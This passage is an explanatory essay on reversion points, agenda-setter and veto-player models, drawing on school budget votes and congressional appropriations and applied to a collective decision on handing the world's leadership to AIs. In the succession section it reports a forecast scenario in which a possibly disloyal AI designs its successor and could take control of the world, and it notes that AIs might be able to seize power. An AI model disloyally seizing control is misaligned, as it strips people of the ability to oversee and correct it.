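# The status quo as reversion point: agenda setting, veto players and a collective decision on AI succession

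## What a reversion point is, and what AI succession means

The reversion point is political scientists' term for the outcome that holds if a group votes down a proposal. In a school budget vote, for example, it can be a contingency budget. In May 2026, voters in Lyndonville, a small school district in western New York, rejected a budget of $19,194,000, which would have raised local taxes by 2.5 percent, by 172 votes to 129. The school board put the same budget to a second vote in June. Turnout doubled, and voters rejected it again, 327 to 292, which forced the district to use a contingency budget (Rivers, 2026, *Lyndonville’s school budget voted down second time, forcing contingency budget*).

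The schools stayed open because New York law requires a board in this position to adopt a contingency budget, on terms set out in the New York State Senate's *Levy of tax for certain purposes without vote; contingency budget* (2019). The district can't levy more tax than it did the year before, must keep busing pupils to and from school, and can't spend a larger share of its budget on administration than it did before. For Lyndonville that meant $266,495 in cuts, which could include clubs, athletics purchases and field trips. A former board member had wanted the board to come back with a smaller budget. But the ballot offered only the board's figure, so a no vote was in effect a vote for the contingency budget.

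Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal built the standard model of votes like this one. Their 1978 paper, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describes a "reversion rule", usually set by law, that determines what happens if voters reject a proposal. The rule is a formula, and the reversion point is the result it gives in a particular place and year. Whoever writes the proposal normally cannot change it.

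### Status quo, default option, disagreement point

Romer and Rosenthal, like many others in the literature, call the reversion point the "status quo". This is unfortunate, because "status quo" ordinarily means the current situation, which often differs from the reversion point. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Authority to borrow*, if a school district has no approved budget for the coming year by the end of June, its board may borrow enough to run the schools on up to 87 percent of the last approved budget. In 2024 the Green Mountain district had a budget of $15.8 million, and The Chester Telegraph's *What's at stake in the June 4 GM school budget vote?* put the 87 percent figure at $13.7 million. A resident who voted no expecting spending to stay the same would have been wrong by about $2 million. The gap can be wider. In Romer and Rosenthal's starkest case, which many Oregon school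 districts then faced, the reversion point is zero spending.

The reversion point also does not have to be something that everyone dislikes. In early 2013 the US Congress was deadlocked over sequestration, automatic cuts to federal spending that would take effect unless the parties agreed on something else. EVIC, an elections research centre at Reed College, highlighted an argument by Scott Adler and John Wilkerson that both congressional parties might by then prefer this reversion point to any deal.

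A rule that keeps policy unchanged does not stop the world from changing. Callander and Martin (2024), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, use the term "policy decay" to describe how an old policy fits less and less well as technology, society and the economy change. In Lyndonville, for example, the tax levy stayed the same and the schools still had to make cuts.

The reversion point also resembles the default option that psychologists study, which is what a person gets by doing nothing. People stick with defaults partly because of status quo bias, which Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes as a tendency to avoid changing established behaviour or beliefs unless the pressure to change is strong enough. The entry also describes the reversal test, a check for this bias. Someone who objects to moving a quantity in one direction is asked whether moving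 it the other way would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present value happens to be about the best one.

A reversion point can affect the outcome of a vote even when voters have no status quo bias. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model know exactly what they want. Each compares the proposal with the reversion point and votes yes if the proposal leaves them at least as well off. Real voters may well have status quo bias too, but removing it would not change the reversion point.

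The concept closest to a reversion point is the disagreement point in John Nash's theory of bargaining, the pair of payoffs (d₁, d₂) that two parties receive if they fail to reach a deal. Nash's solution is the feasible deal that maximises the product of their gains over those payoffs, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Two people who divide 100 and get nothing without a deal end up with 50 each. If the first would get 20 without a deal, the division becomes 60 to 40.

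*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a paper on proposals whose merits one side may be unable to judge, has examples of both set-ups. In its version of Romer and Rosenthal's model, a legislature proposes a policy, an executive accepts or vetoes it, and a veto leaves policy at 0. The reversion point is therefore a policy on the same scale as the proposals. Both sides have to live under it, and their payoffs depend on how far it is from what they want. Suppose the executive would like 20 and the legislature 60, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance. A reversion point of 0 then gives the executive a loss of 400 and the legislature a loss of 3,600. A Nash bargainer can improve their own fallback by finding a better offer elsewhere, without changing the other side's, but a voter usually can't, since moving the reversion point moves it for everyone.

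### Ideal points and the median voter

The models in this field mostly place outcomes on a line, such as the possible amounts of a school budget. Each voter has an ideal point, the outcome he or she likes best. The models usually assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a voter's satisfaction falls as the outcome moves further from the ideal point in either direction.

If five residents have ideal budgets of 16, 17, 18, 20 and 24 million dollars, the median is 18. The residents at 16, 17 and 18 prefer 18 to any larger budget, because the larger budget is further from their ideals. The residents at 18, 20 and 24 prefer it to any smaller budget for the same reason. So the median voter's ideal point beats every alternative in a two-way majority vote. This is the median voter result, which Romer and Rosenthal credit to Bowen in 1943 and Black in 1958. It doesn't depend on how strongly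 people feel, so 18 would still win if the resident at 24 wanted 40 instead.

The argument relies heavily on single-peaked preferences. Romer and Rosenthal think preferences over school spending are likely to be single-peaked where few private alternatives exist. Suppose instead that private schools are available, and three voters must choose among a low, a middle and a high budget. Ann prefers less spending to more. Ben likes the middle budget best, then the high one. Carla wants excellent public schools, but if she can't have them she will pay for a private school and prefer lower taxes, so the middle budget is her worst outcome. Ann and Carla vote for low over middle, Ann and Ben for middle over high, and Ben and Carla for high over low. Every budget loses to another, so majority rule has no stable outcome.

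The result also depends on open competition between proposals. If anyone may offer an alternative, somebody will eventually offer 18. If a single body (the agenda setter) decides what goes on the ballot, the median voter cannot wait for someone else to propose 18 and has to choose between the setter's proposal and the reversion point.

### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

A voting rule sets how many voters must consent before a proposal replaces the reversion point. Simple majority requires more than half, a supermajority rule requires some larger share, and unanimity requires everyone.

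New York uses two of these rules. A school budget normally passes with a simple majority, but it needs 60 percent if it raises the tax levy beyond a limit the state calculates for each district. In May 2026 the New Lebanon district proposed a 6 percent rise against a limit of 4.3 percent. The budget got 58.8 percent of the vote and failed, by seven votes on one parent's count, according to WAMC's *New Lebanon parents frustrated by ongoing uncertainty after failed school budget vote* (2026). Hudson's limit was 5.8 percent, so its proposed 5.8 percent rise needed only a simple majority, and voters passed it the same day. The head of New Lebanon's parent-teacher association blamed the phrase "above the cap", which she thought made the district look greedy. The phrase may have put voters off, but the budget would still have passed under the rule that applied in Hudson.

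This was not an isolated result. NYSUT's *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from the state's teachers' union, lists 645 budgets that passed that May and 29 that failed, 14 of which needed 60 percent of the vote. Most of the 29 districts passed a budget at a second vote in June, and only five ended up on contingency budgets (NYSUT 2026).

The pivot is the voter whose consent decides whether a proposal reaches the required share of votes. In the example of the five residents, suppose the reversion point is 15 and each resident cares only about how far the result is from his or her ideal point. Under simple majority, the pivot for raising the budget is the resident at 18. If the rule requires four votes out of five, it is the resident at 17, and under unanimity it is the resident at 16. The stricter the rule, the less the pivot wants to move from the reversion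 point.

### AI succession and a human-led world

AI succession means a lasting transfer from humans to AIs of the leading role in deciding the world's future. The definition leaves open how well humans would live afterwards. In a human-led world, by contrast, humans keep the final say over the decisions that shape the long-term future, however much they rely on AIs for advice and labour.

Some people want AIs to succeed humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting its own goals throughout history, and reports that ideas in favour of succession have gradually gained momentum. Some supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. A more extreme example is the 2015 attempt to found Way of the Future, a religion that anticipated the worship of a Godhead based on AI.

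"Final say" is hard to define. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, draws a useful distinction in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) between handing over trust and handing over decisions. Humans hand over trust when they put AIs in a position to do humans grave harm and rely on the AIs not to do it. They hand over decisions when the AIs decide outright, or when humans approve more or less whatever the AIs recommend.

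People can hand over trust and decisions to AI on a small or large scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase, and would not notice if it planted a security hole, has handed over a little trust. If the programmer then stops weighing the AI's suggestions and accepts nearly all of them, they have handed over some decisions too. Kokotajlo takes his large-scale examples from *AI 2027*, his group's scenario of the near future. In September 2027 of that scenario, a company hands over trust on the largest scale by giving an AI called Agent-4 the job of designing its own successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, the whole world may plausibly end up under its control. In another branch, set in July 2028, AIs that obey a human oversight committee negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart by themselves. The committee could object, but it has learned that its objections only waste time.

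Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but the way to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour is to study the Vizier. "Human-led" therefore has to mean that humans' decisions make a difference in practice. If an outsider could predict the big decisions from what the AIs want, without considering what the humans want, then humans no longer lead, even if the constitution still puts them in charge.

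Kokotajlo calls both kinds of handoff "spectra rather than binaries", so succession can be placed on a line, like a school budget. On this line, 0 is a fully human-led world and 100 is complete succession, where AIs can decide anything and humans are powerless to stop them. An arrangement in which AIs need the approval of humans who hold firm views and put real effort into checking is near the low end, and the child king's kingdom is well up the scale. The numbers have no natural unit, but the median voter result depends only on the order of the positions. Any argument that uses distances (for instance, that someone whose ideal point is 20 dislikes 0 and 40 equally) needs a further assumption.

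Using a single scale for two kinds of handoff, of decisions and of trust, is a simplification. The scale tracks decisions. Trust is harder to define. A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all chose to, yet it seems odd to say the shareholders have handed over trust. The same commenter doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that clearly feels like handing over trust, which would make such a handoff awkward to put to a vote. The simplification matters little in most cases, because the two handoffs tend to go together. Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine AIs that make all the important decisions but are controlled so tightly that they could not take over if they tried.

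The exception is the middle of the scale. Kokotajlo expects the people in charge of AI programmes to trust AIs too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. There might then be a period in which AIs could seize power but lack the authority to solve problems they would handle better than humans. He is not confident of this, but a voter who shares the worry could reasonably rank the middle below both ends, as Carla did with school budgets. With enough such voters, the median result could fail, so it is not obviously safe to assume that preferences over succession are single-peaked.

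No existing institution could hold a vote on succession on behalf of everyone, but the models still apply wherever a change needs agreement and some default holds without it. Advocates already argue by comparison with that default. A post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing over to AIs partly on the ground that the future is likely to be highly suboptimal by default, so a handoff "must only beat the alternative". That claim is about which outcome is better, but in a vote the alternative also determines which proposals can pass. If a human-led world holds unless enough people agree to change it, how much of the result of a decision on succession depends on that reversion point, and how much on what the voters think of AIs? This question sets aside for now the possibility that a human-led world would not last without an agreement.

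## The setter model: how the reversion point shapes the proposal that passes

In Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model, even if voters' preferences stay fixed, changing the reversion point can move the result of the vote a long way, often in a direction that people don't expect. The worse the reversion point is for the voters, the more the agenda setter can get them to accept.

The model has one setter, who knows what every voter wants and makes one proposal. Nobody can amend it or offer a rival. The voters vote once, and if they reject the proposal, the reversion point takes effect.

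Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget possible. The assumption comes from the economist William Niskanen's work on bureaucrats, but it doesn't require selfishness. A school superintendent may sincerely believe that the schools need more money than most residents want to pay. The paper also considers a setter who has an ideal point and would stop there. That version is more useful here, because some setters want only a limited change.

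### What the pivot will accept

Suppose the possible outcomes lie on a line. Let p be the pivot's ideal point, s the setter's and q the reversion point. Assume that s is above p and that each person's loss equals the distance between the outcome and their ideal point.

The pivot accepts any proposal that is no further from p than q is. If q is below p, the acceptable proposals run from q up to 2p − q, which is as far above p as q is below it. With p = 40 and q = 20, they run from 20 to 60. The pivot's consent is enough, because everyone with an ideal point above 40 prefers 60 to 20, and they form a majority with the pivot. This range is the winset, the set of outcomes that could replace the reversion point.

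The setter then picks the point in the winset that is closest to s. The result depends on where q lies:

- If q is at most 2p − s, the outcome is s. The reversion point is so bad for the pivot that even the setter's favourite outcome is no worse.
- If q is between 2p − s and p, the outcome is 2p − q, the most that the pivot will accept.
- If q is between p and s, the outcome is q. The pivot would accept only something lower, which the setter doesn't want.
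- If q is above s, the outcome is s. The setter and the pivot both want to come down from q, and the setter can stop at s.

If p = 40 and s = 100, a reversion point of 0 gives an outcome of 80, a reversion point of 20 gives 60, and a reversion point of 40 gives 40. Within this range, each one-point drop in the reversion point raises the outcome by one point, even though voters' preferences stay the same. If s were 70, the setter could get exactly 70 with a reversion point of 0.

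The pivot gains nothing, because outcomes of 80 and 0 are both 40 away from the pivot's ideal point. Voters with ideal points below 40 end up worse off than if the proposal had failed, and all the gains go to the setter and the voters with ideal points above 40.

The exact figures assume that a voter's loss equals the distance between the outcome and the voter's ideal point. If the pivot minds each unit of overspending twice as much as each unit of underspending, the setter gets 60 rather than 80 when the reversion point is 0. But the direction of the effect requires only single-peaked preferences.

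A stricter voting rule helps the voters, because it moves the pivot towards the reversion point. The five residents have ideal budgets of 16, 17, 18, 20 and 24 million dollars, and the reversion point is 15 million. A setter who wants the largest possible budget gets 21 million under simple majority, 19 million if four residents must agree, and 17 million under unanimity. But a lower reversion point can cancel this protection. If it drops from 15 to 11 million, the setter gets 21 million even under unanimity.

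Romer and Rosenthal also conclude that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without their approval, a result they call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". In the example with p = 40 and s = 100, suppose the board could spend 30 without a vote. The reversion point would rise from 0 to 30, and the outcome would fall from 80 to 50. Everyone with an ideal point below 65 would prefer this, including most of the people likely to object to a tax imposed without a vote.

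### Dominated reversion points, a bridge and zero-base budgeting

The formula covers reversion points on the same line as the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal also prove a result for reversion points that differ in other ways, such as how well the schools run or who pays for them. One reversion point dominates another if no voter is worse off under it and at least one is better off. Their first proposition is that the setter never gets a larger budget against the dominant reversion point than against the dominated one. This depends only on how voters rank the two, not on which one costs more. Any voter who would accept a proposal over the better reversion point would also accept it over the worse one, so every proposal that passes against the better one also passes against the worse one, and the setter may be able to pass a larger budget.

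Often neither reversion point dominates, because some residents prefer a lower budget. The second proposition covers this case. If two reversion points differ only in the amount spent, and both are below the median ideal budget, the budget that passes against the lower one is at least as large as the budget that passes against the higher one. If preferences are single-peaked, a voter who prefers 60 to 20 has an ideal budget above 20. That voter likes 0 even less than 20, and so will also vote for 60 against 0. Lowering the reversion point therefore cannot lose the setter any votes.

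The paper illustrates the argument with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and spend as much as it can. Building the new bridge means destroying the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three voters would each value a new bridge of their favourite size at 10 points and lose points for every million dollars above or below its cost. The first voter's favourite costs $2 million, and this voter loses 1 point per million. The second voter's costs $4 million, with a loss of 4 points per million, and the third voter's costs $6 million, with a loss of 2 points per million.

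| Value of the old bridge to each voter | Most expensive new bridge that passes | Voters who vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | $11 million | those who want $2 million and $6 million |
| 6 points | $6 million | those who want $2 million and $6 million |
| 8 points | $4 million | those who want $2 million and $4 million |
| 9 points | none | no majority for any proposal |

The department can spend less when the old bridge is in better condition. In standard cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, the old bridge's condition doesn't affect the best size for the new one, provided that replacement is worthwhile. When the old bridge is worthless, all three voters approve $11 million even though they would rather spend $6 million, because nobody can propose spending $6 million.

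The voter in the middle, who wants $4 million, votes no in the first two rows. So the setter does not always need the support of the voter with the median ideal point. That support is necessary when every voter's loss equals the distance from their ideal point, but here some voters mind a wrong-sized bridge much more than others do. In Romer and Rosenthal's own example, the decisive voter changes four times as the old bridge improves.

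The example also shows an advantage of giving one setter a monopoly, which is that the setter always produces a decision. When the old bridge is one of the options, open competition between proposals may have no stable outcome, even if everyone has single-peaked preferences about the new bridge.

Romer and Rosenthal apply the model, more speculatively, to zero-base budgeting. In the mid-1970s members of Congress proposed that every federal programme justify its budget from zero at least every five years, to get rid of outdated spending. They warned that this could raise spending instead. Suppose an agency controls the proposal, the pivot in Congress wants to give it 40, and last year's budget of 30 continues if the proposal fails. The agency can get at most 50. If the budget would instead fall to zero, the agency can get up to 80.

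This depends on how much the pivot values the programme. If the pivot wants to abolish it, a reversion point of 30 protects the agency, and zero-base budgeting works as intended. The danger comes with programmes that a majority would never allow to disappear, and it is greater if the congressional committees are too busy to examine the agency's requests closely.

### Amendments and the power to refuse

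Legislatures call a take-it-or-leave-it vote a closed rule. Under an open rule, members may amend the proposal before the final vote. If a bill reaches the floor under an open rule, the median voter result applies, so if the median member's ideal point is 40, the outcome is 40 whatever the reversion point is.

A committee may be able to prevent that by refusing to propose anything, which political scientists call gatekeeping. Under an open rule the committee knows that any bill it sends to the floor will end up at 40. It therefore compares 40 with the reversion point and stays silent if it prefers the reversion point. For a committee with an ideal point of 100, the three arrangements compare like this:

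| Reversion point | Closed rule | Open rule, any member can start a bill | Open rule, committee can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 120 | 100 | 40 | 120 |

A committee can block change by refusing to send a bill, but this power doesn't help it move far from a low reversion point. If the reversion point is 0, the committee can threaten to send no bill, but carrying out the threat would only hurt the committee, because it prefers 40 to 0. In the last row, the committee and the median member would both rather have 100 than 120. But members can't promise not to amend a bill of 100 down to 40, so the committee sends nothing and the outcome stays at 120.

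An open rule may also leave the setter more power than the table suggests, because somebody still decides the order in which members vote on amendments. Many theorists had concluded that this power is nearly dictatorial if everyone votes sincerely and much weaker if everyone votes strategically. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that they had considered only one kind of agenda. It proves that the setter's influence grows, even over strategic voters, when the agenda can take any form that common parliamentary practice allows. None of this affects a single yes-or-no vote, where the best strategy is to vote for the outcome one prefers.

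### Oregon's school referendums

Oregon was a good place to test the model because a rule from 1916 fixed each school district's reversion point. A district could levy taxes up to a limit without asking its voters. Romer and Rosenthal give the limit, slightly simplified, as a base tied to the district's 1916 spending, compounded at 6 percent a year. A dollar of base in 1916 therefore allowed about $25 in 1971. Many districts had a small base or none, and needed a vote every year to keep their schools open. The reversion point varied a lot across districts, and the people who wrote the budget proposals couldn't change it.

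The model predicts that, other things being equal, a district with a low base will spend more than a district with a high one. If the median voter always got the spending they preferred, the base would make no difference.

School officials knew that the low reversion point helped them pass levies. Verne Duncan, the state superintendent, described the old routine to the Los Angeles Times in *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985): "if you don't vote for the levy, we're going to close the schools". Few people could imagine that happening, he said, so they voted yes.

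By 1985 the threat of school closure was failing in some places. Sandy, a town of 3,900 east of Portland, had lost four of its six lumber mills, and its voters rejected the school levy three times that year. The board cut $114,000 from its request and warned that the schools would close unless the levy passed. It failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed three days later. About three-quarters of voters in the state no longer had children in school, and the mayor said that some people in Sandy were choosing between schools and meals. Closure as the reversion point gives voters a reason to pass a levy only if they would rather pay the tax than have the schools close.

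By then the theory no longer assumed that the setter knows everything. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had added uncertain turnout and a series of votes. The Oregon tests followed. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) report in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that two of the three had predicted school spending significantly better than the standard median-voter equation did, once they took the reversion point into account.

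Their own test covers 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They predicted the proposed spending per pupil from household income, the number of pupils per family, what an extra dollar of spending would cost a typical household in tax, and the reversion point. They also estimated that a reversion point below $211 per pupil is too low to run the schools at all. The average proposal was $957. Districts just below the $211 threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just above it. The standard error is fairly large, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 26 percent.

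Voters also responded to the size of the proposal as the model predicts. The average yes vote in the first round was 53.5 percent. The researchers estimate that a board asking for $50 per pupil too much would have got 44.6 percent.

Other results fit the simple model badly. A setter with full information would never lose, and would ask for so much that every vote was close to 50 percent. But 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote, and the yes votes varied widely. Above the threshold, proposed spending was nearly 2 percent higher where the reversion point was 10 percent higher, which is the opposite of the second proposition. Ladha and colleagues note that the theory allows either sign when turnout is uncertain. Districts with large bases may also have always been keener on spending, which is hard to rule out when comparing different districts in a single year.

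The most surprising estimate is that voters behaved almost as if state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, did not exist, so they thought the reversion point was lower than it was. If they had known about the aid, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. The setters apparently gained from this mistake. Stevens and Mason (1996), however, in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large districts in Oregon's votes of 1981 to 1986 used state aid to replace local property tax nearly dollar for dollar, which suggests that voters' ignorance of the aid in 1971 did not last everywhere. These districts still used low reversion points to get more than the median voter wanted.

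A better test came when Oregon changed the rule. In May 1987 voters approved an amendment, known as the "safety net", that let a district keep levying as much property tax as its voters had last approved (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*). In districts with no base, the reversion point rose from roughly zero to roughly last year's budget.

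From 1987 to 1990 the reversion point was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, used this change to test the model again. They found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion point. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison, because the rule changed for districts in the same state and the theory had predicted the direction of the effect nearly ten years earlier. It still isn't a clean experiment, because the tax revolt in towns like Sandy had begun before the safety net, and voters might have become harder to frighten in any case.

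Districts quickly began to use the new fallback. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported that 19 used it after levies failed in August 1987, and another 18 after votes in mid-September. Before the amendment, their boards would have had to win another vote or shut the schools.

Districts in the safety net could still face severe cuts. By May 1989, 48 of the state's 303 districts were in it, according to *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989). One of them, in Josephine County, had $800,000 less revenue than two years before. It had laid off 65 employees, had no art, music or physical education teachers, and for a time had stopped all its school buses.

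The model also seems to fit some setters better than others. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), which covers 544 New York school districts in 1975–76, found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps board members in small districts hold back because they have to face their neighbours after the vote, though this is a guess. If so, setters do not always use their agenda power fully.

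### Appropriations in the US Congress

Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, tested the model on a different pair of players, Congress and the president. Each year Congress passes bills that fund federal agencies, and the president can sign or veto them. Congress is the setter, and the president is usually the pivot, unless two-thirds of both chambers would override a veto.

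The legal reversion point is zero, since an agency without an appropriation has no money. In practice, a continuing resolution usually sets the reversion point. This is a stopgap law that Congress routinely passes to keep money flowing when a fiscal year starts without a budget. For over a century, these resolutions mostly let an agency spend at last year's rate or at the rate in the bills the House or both chambers had passed, whichever was lowest.

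Kiewiet and McCubbins argue that the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the funding bills, could not credibly exploit the legal reversion point of zero by threatening to let funding lapse, because most committee members would hate to see the agencies close. If the committee ever had members who didn't mind, the rest of Congress would punish it for extortion. Kiewiet and McCubbins see the continuing resolution as a kind of insurance that members of Congress take out against their own committee.

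Oregon's boards could make the same threat because they had no such way out. If voters rejected a board's proposals enough times, the law left the district without money, even if the board regretted it.

In the model, when the reversion point is low, a veto can pull spending down but cannot push it up. Suppose an agency received 100 last year and Congress wants to give it 120. If the president would like 105, he will accept anything up to 110, so Congress has to stop there. If he would like 150, he will sign a bill for 120, since a veto would leave the agency with 100. The two-thirds override limits the president further. If the member whose support is needed to override would like 108, a bill for 116 will survive a veto, so a president who wants 105 can bring spending down only to 116.

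The test used the budgets of 43 agencies from 1948 to 1979, with 1,230 observations. Kiewiet and McCubbins measured the president's requests and the final budgets relative to the previous year's budget, and compared cases where the president wanted less than Congress with cases where he wanted more. When he wanted less, each extra 1 percent in his request went with an extra 1.01 percent in the final budget. When he wanted more, it went with only 0.46 percent, a statistically significant difference. The share of Democrats on the Appropriations Committee, the unemployment rate and the election calendar also affected budgets, but only when the president wanted more than Congress.

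This result may be circular, because the researchers inferred who wanted more by comparing the president's request with the final budget. To address this, they replaced the classification with an estimated probability, and the result held. Their stand-in for the president's request had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the real one, but a simpler regression gave much the same answer, which is somewhat reassuring.

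The vetoes are consistent with this. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in those years, and never because a bill spent too little. Jimmy Carter vetoed a 1978 public works bill that spent less than he had asked for, but he objected that its new projects would cost more in the long run.

The model wrongly predicts that a president who wants more has no influence, which would make the 0.46 zero. Presidents can also persuade, trade favours and appeal to the public. Congress votes on bills that bundle many agencies, so a president may accept less in one place to get more in another. The reversion point explains much of the difference between the two situations, but it isn't the president's only source of bargaining power.

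The pattern should reverse if the reversion point is high, as it is for farm price supports. If Congress passes nothing, supports return to levels set in a 1938 law, which were much higher than the levels at the time of the study. In this case, the veto should help only a president who wants higher supports than Congress does.

### Laboratory tests, rival proposals and other limits

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested the setter's power directly by giving one participant a monopoly on proposals to a voting group. The monopolist gained a strong bargaining position but could not simply impose his or her favourite outcome from among those that would beat the reversion point. In the model the pivot accepts a deal that leaves him or her no better off than no deal, but real people seem to expect more. An experiment with small groups that talk face to face may exaggerate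 this, because thousands of voters in a referendum can't bargain with the school board as a body.

Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They model the agency and the legislature as bargaining with each other, and show that an agency that wants the largest possible budget won't necessarily get one that is too large. Where voters can organise and respond, 2p − q is better understood as the most a setter could get than as a forecast.

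The model also assumes a single vote, whereas Oregon's boards could return to the voters several times a year. It assumes that both sides know the facts, but the voters who overlooked state aid show how a setter can gain when one side doesn't. The assumption also failed in Sandy, where a setter with full information would never have closed the schools.

The model's most important assumption is probably that only the setter can make a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal ended their 1978 paper with the open question of whether competition for the setter's role would bring the outcome back to the median voter. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tested competing proposals in three-person committees. Her results suggest that duplicating a bureau's functions is not enough to bring the outcome back to the median.

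The model offers one reason why. Suppose p = 40, the reversion point is 0, and two agencies that would both like 100 may each make a proposal. If one offers 80, the other has no reason to offer less, because it also wants a high outcome, so the voters still end up at 80. But a rival who would like 20 can beat 80 by offering 20, which is closer to 40. The agency then has to offer less than 60 to win, the rival has to raise its offer in response, and they go on until both offer 40.

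## Veto players: how many must agree before anything changes

In the setter model, a proposal passes if one pivot consents, but many real decisions need several separate consents. A federal law in the United States needs the consent of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a veto. Under a coalition government, a law usually needs the consent of every party in the coalition. Each extra consent required can make the reversion point harder, or even impossible, to replace.

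*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. Institutional veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, get this power from the constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. A small coalition party has no constitutional veto, but it can bring down the government if its partners ignore it. A liberal leader in a Danish coalition said, "We could stop everything we did not like."

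In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) mostly uses "status quo" to mean the reversion point. He notes that "default solution" would be a better term, but keeps the usual phrase because the status quo and the default solution normally coincide. He cites Herbert Döring's study of eighteen Western European countries from 1981 to 1991, in which parliaments held a final vote against the status quo on 73 percent of 541 bills.

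### Which outcomes can replace the reversion point

Suppose three parties govern together and must all agree on how much to spend on railways, from 0 to 100 million. Their preferred amounts are 20, 50 and 70 million, and each party's loss is the difference between the amount spent and the amount it prefers.

If the reversion point is 10, the party at 20 will accept anything up to 30. The other two would go much higher, but they need that party's agreement, so the winset runs from 10 to 30. If the reversion point is 0, the winset runs from 0 to 40. As in the setter model, a worse reversion point makes a bigger change possible.

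Now suppose the reversion point is 45. The party at 20 objects to any increase, and the parties at 50 and 70 object to any cut. The winset is empty, so spending stays at 45 even though none of the three parties wanted that level.

The same is true of every amount from 20 to 70. This range is the core, the set of outcomes that no permitted coalition can replace once they are in place. When outcomes lie on a line and each veto player acts as one person, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest.

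The coalition's spending depends on where it starts as well as on the core. If spending starts at 25 it stays at 25, and if it starts at 65 it stays at 65. Two countries with identical parties could spend very different amounts for decades only because they started at different levels.

Tsebelis uses "policy stability" to mean how hard it is to move policy far from the reversion point, and he measures it by the size of the winset, the set of policies that could defeat the reversion point. When the winset is small, few proposals can pass, and outside constraints may well rule those out too. Any change that passes has to be small, and if changing a policy takes time or money, a small change may not be worth making.

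In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) doesn't treat stability as good or bad in itself. Whether people want a system that protects the status quo depends on whether they like the status quo. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and is surprised by how often people ignore it.

### Adding a veto player, and the absorption rule

The effect of adding a fourth party to the coalition depends on that party's position. The table gives the furthest amount that can replace each reversion point.

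| Reversion point | Parties at 20, 50 and 70 | With a fourth at 40 | With a fourth at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 45 | no change possible | no change possible | no change possible |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | no change possible |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The party at 40 changes nothing in any row. Tsebelis calls a veto player like this "absorbed". The party at 90 widens the core from 20–70 to 20–90, so the parties can no longer change a reversion point of 80, which three parties could have lowered to 60.

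A party prefers a new amount to the reversion point if its ideal point is on the new amount's side of the halfway mark between the two. If the parties at 20 and 70 are both on that side, everyone between them is too. The party at 40 therefore never has a reason to veto a change that the parties at 20 and 70 both want. The same argument works with several issues, where the halfway mark becomes a line or a plane. Adding a party with a veto blocks no further changes if its ideal point lies in the area that the others' ideal points enclose.

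An extra veto player can never make the winset larger, since it can only refuse changes the others would have accepted. But counting veto players can be misleading, because the distance between them also matters. Two parties that want spending of 20 and 50 can agree to cut it from 60 to 40, but if the second party wanted 70, spending would stay at 60. Adding twenty parties between 20 and 70 would make no difference, while adding one at 90 could block changes that the first two would accept.

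The theory makes a firmer prediction about systems with many veto players than about those with few. If veto players' preferences are far apart, big changes are impossible from most starting points. A single veto player can change policy whenever it likes, but it may prefer the status quo.

To count veto players, Tsebelis starts with the institutions that have a constitutional veto. If a stable majority controls a chamber, he replaces the chamber with the parties in that majority. Then he removes any player that the others absorb. In France, for instance, the president has to sign government ordinances, but this hardly matters when he and the parliamentary majority are on the same side, because the majority absorbs him. When the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the government had to put the same measures to parliament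 as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto.

### Veto players that are groups

Most veto players are groups, such as parties or chambers, whose members disagree. If a group decides by simple majority among options that lie along a single line, it acts like its median member. With two issues, its decisions are less predictable.

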